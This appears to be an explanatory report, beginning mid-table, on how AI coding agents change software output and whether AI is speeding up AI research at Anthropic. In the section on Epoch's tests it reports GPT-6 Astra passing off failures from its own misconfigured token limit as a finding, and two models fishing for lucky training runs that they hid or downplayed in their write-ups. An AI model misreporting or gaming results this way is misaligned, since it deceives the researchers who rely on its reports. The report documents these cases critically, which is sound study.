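| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
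| Resolved issues and completed projects | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

Firms resolve a Jira issue once its code is in use, so resolved issues are closer to finished software than pull requests are. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%, but a rise of 5% or 10% would fit the data. Pull requests rose 23%, so pass-through, the share of a gain in coding output that shows up in finished software, was at most 12/23, or about half.

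Review seems to have absorbed much of the rest. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Each revision sends the change back to the review queue. If the chance that a change needs another round rises from 20% to 30%, the average number of reviews per change rises from 1.25 (1/0.8) to 1.43 (1/0.7). With 23% more pull requests as well, the total number of reviews would rise by 41%.

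Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms had taken on larger issues, which would hide a gain in output. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. Firms also did not clearly use the gain to employ fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If output had risen by 12% and the number of engineers had fallen by 13.8%, both at the limits of the estimates, each engineer would be producing 30% more, which matches the rise in lines of code. Both figures are unlikely to be at their limits, but output per engineer may have risen by more than total output.

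The study measures adoption by firm, so its averages include engineers who never use the agent. If a third of a firm's engineers wrote 90% more code and the rest wrote no more, the average increase would still be 30%. This dilutes the measured effects on both coding and output, so it probably distorts the pass-through less than either figure. The data also end in March 2026, before Claude Fable 5 came out, and firms that adopted agents late had little time to change how they work.

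Resolved issues are also an imperfect measure of output. Counting them doesn't show how valuable the work was, and it misses improvements that nobody filed as an issue. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or cleaning up old code. The count also doesn't show how long each issue takes, which can change even if a firm resolves the same number each month. Jellyfish says pull requests are getting through faster in its own data, which is hard to reconcile with longer reviews. But it gives no figures, and it was commenting on an earlier version of the study that covered about 500 companies.

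### From code to releases

Pass-through was also low in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and was described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* in September 2026. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Matching them with developers from the same year would have been less reliable, since many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

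The table shows output, as a multiple of output without AI, after developers had adopted autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests rose by 150% and releases by 30%, a pass-through of 20%. This is consistent with Chen and Stratton's upper limit of about half. The coding gains are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because Demirer and colleagues measured people who used the tools instead of averaging over whole firms.

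The number of releases probably understates the gain in finished software, though. With 2.5 times the pull requests and 1.3 times the releases, the average release would contain 1.9 times as many pull requests, and some of those presumably improved the software. The study also relies mainly on public projects and leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Their results imply that the two are poor substitutes, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. With their estimate of how poor (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), the gain at one stage is:

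G = [θ/A³ + (1 − θ)/H³]^(−1/3)

A is the growth in what arrives from the stage before, H is the growth in effective human effort at this stage, and θ is how much the stage depends on what arrives. Growth figures are multiples, so H = 1 means no change in human effort. If θ is one half (an invented value) and human effort stays the same, 1.23 times as many pull requests produce 1.09 times as much output, which is within Chen and Stratton's limit. With 2.5 times as many pull requests, output is 1.23 times as high, and with an unlimited supply it is only 1.26 times as high. Developers who moved the time they saved on coding into review would raise H and increase output further.

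Some of the gain disappears even after release. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

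### Why people still correct the work

Reviews would become quicker if agents' work rarely needed correcting. Epoch AI tests how close models are to that by giving them tasks from its own work and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

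Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in an earlier round in October met an average of 65% of the criteria for an employee's work. A person can still have more than 35% of the work left, because the models' mistakes have to be found and fixed. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Somebody reading only the summary could easily believe it, so a reviewer has to look at the individual runs to catch the mistake, and then somebody has to run the experiment again.

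Epoch's work differs from typical software development. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks, so a well-specified code change probably needs less correction than these scores suggest.

Code can pass its tests and still need work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Newer models may do better.

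A person can stop checking a type of task once the agent almost always gets it right. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step. Until an agent is that reliable, it can improve quickly without saving much checking. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects, many of them in fields such as architecture and video. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out. A client who can't tell in advance which projects will be good still has to check them all.

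### Handing review to AI

A company can remove the added review delay without automating all of its reviewing, because review queues shrink as steeply as they grow. When 23% more pull requests pushed the reviewer from 75% busy to 92%, W rose from 2 hours to 6.5. If half of all pull requests could safely skip human review, the reviewer would be busy 46% of the time and W would fall to 56 minutes, less than half of what it was before the company used agents.

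*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the pull requests got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting up their work.

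The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had tripled, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. People also read less closely. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without a comment doubled.

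Throughput doubled, but He et al. report that the time from first commit to merge increased across the company. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. AI may have written the harder changes, which would explain part of that difference. Late in the study period, the company began approving some changes automatically, which cut the wait for many of them.

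Code quality didn't visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures miss code that works but is hard to maintain, and defects in code from early 2026 had little time to appear.

The company also had unusually good conditions, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Because automated review reached everyone at about the same time, He and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the doubling depended on it. They put AI's total contribution between 1.5x and 2.09x.

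Other evidence on skipping human review is weaker. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents in public projects in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. Codex's pull requests took a median of 11 minutes to merge, and people reviewed 39% of them. Cursor's took a median of 4.3 hours, and people reviewed 87.5%. The difference suggests that review accounts for hours of waiting, but the agents worked on different projects, and some developers may have read the code before opening the pull request.

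More submissions can also mean more wasted reviews. In Tessl's podcast episode *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026), Jellyfish's head of research says that teams have doubled their pull requests with AI, while the share of AI-written ones that get merged has dropped from 80% to 60%. If those rates applied to all its pull requests, a team would merge 1.5 times as many as before and reject or abandon four times as many. The merge rate fell less at the company that He and colleagues studied, from 91% to 85%.

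### Better tests and different teams

Automatic tests can save review time by catching faults while the agent is still working, so it can fix them without sending the change through the queue again. If better tests cut the share of reviews that lead to another round from 30% to 10%, the average number of reviews per change would fall by 22%, from 1.43 to 1.11.

Agents don't always supply such tests themselves. In Amplifying's sample, 41% of Codex's pull requests and 18% of those by Google's agent Jules changed tests, though some of the other pull requests probably didn't need test changes. METR's work with maintainers also shows that passing tests can't replace review unless the tests cover what maintainers care about. The company &above says it has overhauled its review and testing, but LeadDev gives no delivery times from before and after, so it isn't clear how much time this saved.

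Reorganizing a team takes longer than buying an agent. At the company with the doubling goal, output barely changed when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, though productive developers may also use AI more. Managers' output rose the most, by 86%, perhaps because agents let people who had written little code contribute again. Ng sees teams moving toward fewer engineers per product manager, in some cases one to one, which would put more people on deciding what to build.

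Demirer and colleagues' formula suggests that moving people toward the bottleneck could raise output substantially. With θ at one half, 2.5 times as many pull requests and the same human effort produce 1.23 times as much output. If the team also increased its effective review effort by half, by moving people or giving reviewers better tools, output would rise to 1.77 times the original level. Without that extra effort, output would reach only 1.26 times the original level, even with unlimited code.

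## Do faster agents speed up the making of better agents?

Faster agents appear to be speeding up the making of better agents at Anthropic. The company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and AI is probably responsible for most of the current gain. This speedup could still be a one-time step. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

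### A minimal feedback model

Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months to make, and each improvement makes the next one arrive r times as fast:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ / r

| r | Months for each of the first five improvements | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady pace |
| 1.25 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | Progress accelerates |

With r at 1.25, any number of improvements would fit inside 60 months. In practice, something outside the formula, such as the time it takes to train a model, would prevent this. With r at 0.8, agents still get better, but each improvement takes longer than the last.

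We can write r as u/d, where each improvement makes research u times as fast and the next improvement takes d times as much work. If research becomes 25% faster but the next improvement takes 25% more work, r is 1.

Both u and d can change over time. In the earlier example, where agents did 40% of the work and doubled in speed with each improvement, the waits fell from 12 months toward 7.2. If each improvement also takes 10% more work than the one before, the waits are 12, 10.6, 10.2, 10.4 and 11 months. Progress speeds up briefly and then slows, even though the agents are 16 times faster by the fifth improvement.

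### Limits from compute

AI researchers also need computer time to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes research output with a standard formula from economics:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is the thinking done by people and AI (which economists call labor), γ is the weight on compute, and σ measures how easily labor can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how much faster research gets with more labor if γ is one half and compute stays the same.

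| Labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |

At σ = 0.5 this is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, so research can never become more than twice as fast. One argument against a σ this low is that companies would then spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and AI companies don't seem to have done that.

The value of σ also affects whether r stays above 1. If σ is 1, every doubling of labor makes research 1.41x faster, so r exceeds 1 as long as each improvement is less than 41% harder to find than the last. If σ is 0.5, the first doubling makes research 1.33x faster, the second 1.2x and the third 1.11x, so r soon falls below 1 even if improvements get harder to find only slowly.

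Better agents earn money that companies can spend on chips, so compute can grow too. Todd calculates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold earlier in 2026. This feedback is slower than feedback through software because it requires building factories and power stations. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, an assumption that rules out runaway progress from software alone.

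A large speedup also doesn't guarantee that r is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that full automation of AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It treats as a separate question whether progress then accelerates or slows.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR look for this kind of acceleration inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*,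 notes that METR did not have access to all of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows the index rising by about 15 points per year until October 2025 and about 29 per year afterward. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

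METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x, a wider range than the confidence interval.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend.

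METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If it accounts for 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone makes progress 1.72x as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

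Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors. The redacted evidence includes METR's reasons for ruling out compute and for crediting AI. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

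Anthropic's figures are close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

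### From 2x progress to 10x labor

Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than 2x. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra argues that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the acceleration. If each used to supply half of the growth, doubling total growth requires software progress to be 3x as fast, because software must supply its original half plus an amount equal to the entire old total. If software used to supply two-thirds, its progress must be 2.5x as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

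To estimate how much labor the faster software progress requires, Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is 1. Software progress then rises with the square root of labor, so a 2x to 3x gain needs 4x to 9x as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers isn't growing any faster than before. Cotra therefore estimates that AI must now be speeding up labor by about 10x to sustain the new pace after several months.

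This chain magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table repeats the calculation across METR's range, assuming that software previously supplied half of the growth and omitting Cotra's last adjustment. It adds a column for σ = 0.5.

| Speedup of overall progress due to AI | Software progress | Labor, if σ = 1 | Labor, if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x | 4x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 9x |
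| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x | Impossible |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | Impossible |
| 3x | 5x | 25x | Impossible |

If AI has doubled the pace, compute must be a weaker bottleneck than σ = 0.5 implies. Someone confident that compute is a strong bottleneck should therefore doubt that AI caused the whole doubling.

Cotra's 10x is also much higher than an earlier estimate of the labor speedup. In April, Greenblatt estimated Anthropic's labor speedup at about 1.55x, which on Cotra's assumptions would speed up software progress by 1.24x and overall progress by only 1.12x. To reach 10x, labor would have to become more than six times as fast between April and November. New models could explain part of such a rise, but it seems at least as likely that one of the estimates is far off.

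Cotra also cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their speedup at about 12x, but these add little support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Cotra then extends the trend, with more capable models speeding up researchers further, which brings more capable models sooner. A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if the doubling is real, AI is its main cause, and r stays above 1 as ideas get harder to find. METR's assessment is mostly about the first two conditions.

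### Forecasts after the assessment

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also calculate a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

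| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' reported labor speedups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

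The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's data. The last method also gives a later date if the runs must match a 1.2x speedup in May. But the first method doesn't assume any further acceleration, so if it's right, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if r is 1.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

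Greenblatt also underestimated this year's acceleration, having expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers* summarizes a forecast, made before METR's assessment and apparently by Greenblatt, of when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. The forecast gives a 19% chance that this happens by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. The AI Futures Project defines its milestone differently, so the two forecasts are only roughly comparable.

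Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should have moved earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### What agents find on their own

Agents working alone have had much less dramatic results in tests. One test is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

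METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7x speedup, adapted ideas 3.0x, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6x. These multiply to about 32x, which matches the total apart from rounding.

Agents and people share credit for four of the records. All four used imported or adapted ideas, none of them deep. One agent found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and many recent human records were similar. We also can't tell from the contest how many attempts failed before each success.

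Shallow ideas can still be valuable. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about 21x of the speedup, and deeper ones only about 1.5x. But most of the early records came from applying published research, while a third of the later ones relied on new ideas. A leading AI company has less to catch up on, so the later records are probably a better guide to its work.

In July 2026, METR used the same contest to measure how much useful work agents can do on a given budget. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. Answers from two prolific contributors suggested that cutting training time by 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

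METR then gave six agents more than $10,000 each for tokens and experiments. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, even the best agent was competitive only up to an improvement of about 1.2%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training faster, but METR judged only about 70% of their changes good enough to keep.

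METR thinks its harness was inefficient, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would help, but the agents also stopped finding good ideas. An agent that finds only certain kinds of improvement can beat a person at first and then stop making progress, and if it were run again, it would mostly find the same improvements.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by giving two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a recent method designed by humans, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

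Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping whichever happened to score best. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. A researcher would therefore have to check all of this work.

The models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method in training, scored highest by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short. Fable 5.1 tried to build the same method and gave up after several failed experiments.

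### How the two sides answer each other

People who expect rapid feedback can reply that these tests leave out the human researcher. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. If people choose the goals and agents run the experiments, research can speed up a lot even if the agents invent nothing. The tests also used older models than the ones METR assessed in October, and Epoch's test covers only one invention.

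The reply is more convincing for a moderate speedup than for a 10x one. By Amdahl's law, researchers can do their old work 10x faster only if the parts that agents can't speed up took less than a tenth of their time before agents. Choosing goals, judging results and checking for lucky runs probably took more than that. Researchers could get around this limit by running many more experiments in place of careful thought, but those experiments need compute.

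Data from OpenAI also suggest uneven progress. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run the company's models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI considers this consistent with a meaningful acceleration, but doubts that overall progress will keep pace with those measures.

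Skeptics also have other explanations for the rise in Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that the data are best fit by one straight line for reasoning models and another for earlier models. Progress with reasoning models is two to three times as fast as with earlier models, but the rate is steady. METR's baseline period includes both kinds of model, so some of its 1.9x could come from the switch to reasoning models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that the jump with Mythos Preview may have come from an unusually large model or from heavier tuning to Anthropic's own benchmarks.

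METR's answer on compute is firm but relies on redacted evidence. The reasoning-model explanation is harder to dismiss, because METR thinks other factors helped start the acceleration. That explanation would also fit a lasting increase in pace with r at 1.

A steady pace would still be enough for the AI Futures Project's straight-line forecast if higher index scores bring a matching rise in research ability. Naam disputes that they do. Time horizons derived from such scores differ from those measured on real work by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than in the *AI 2027* scenario or on METR's trend.
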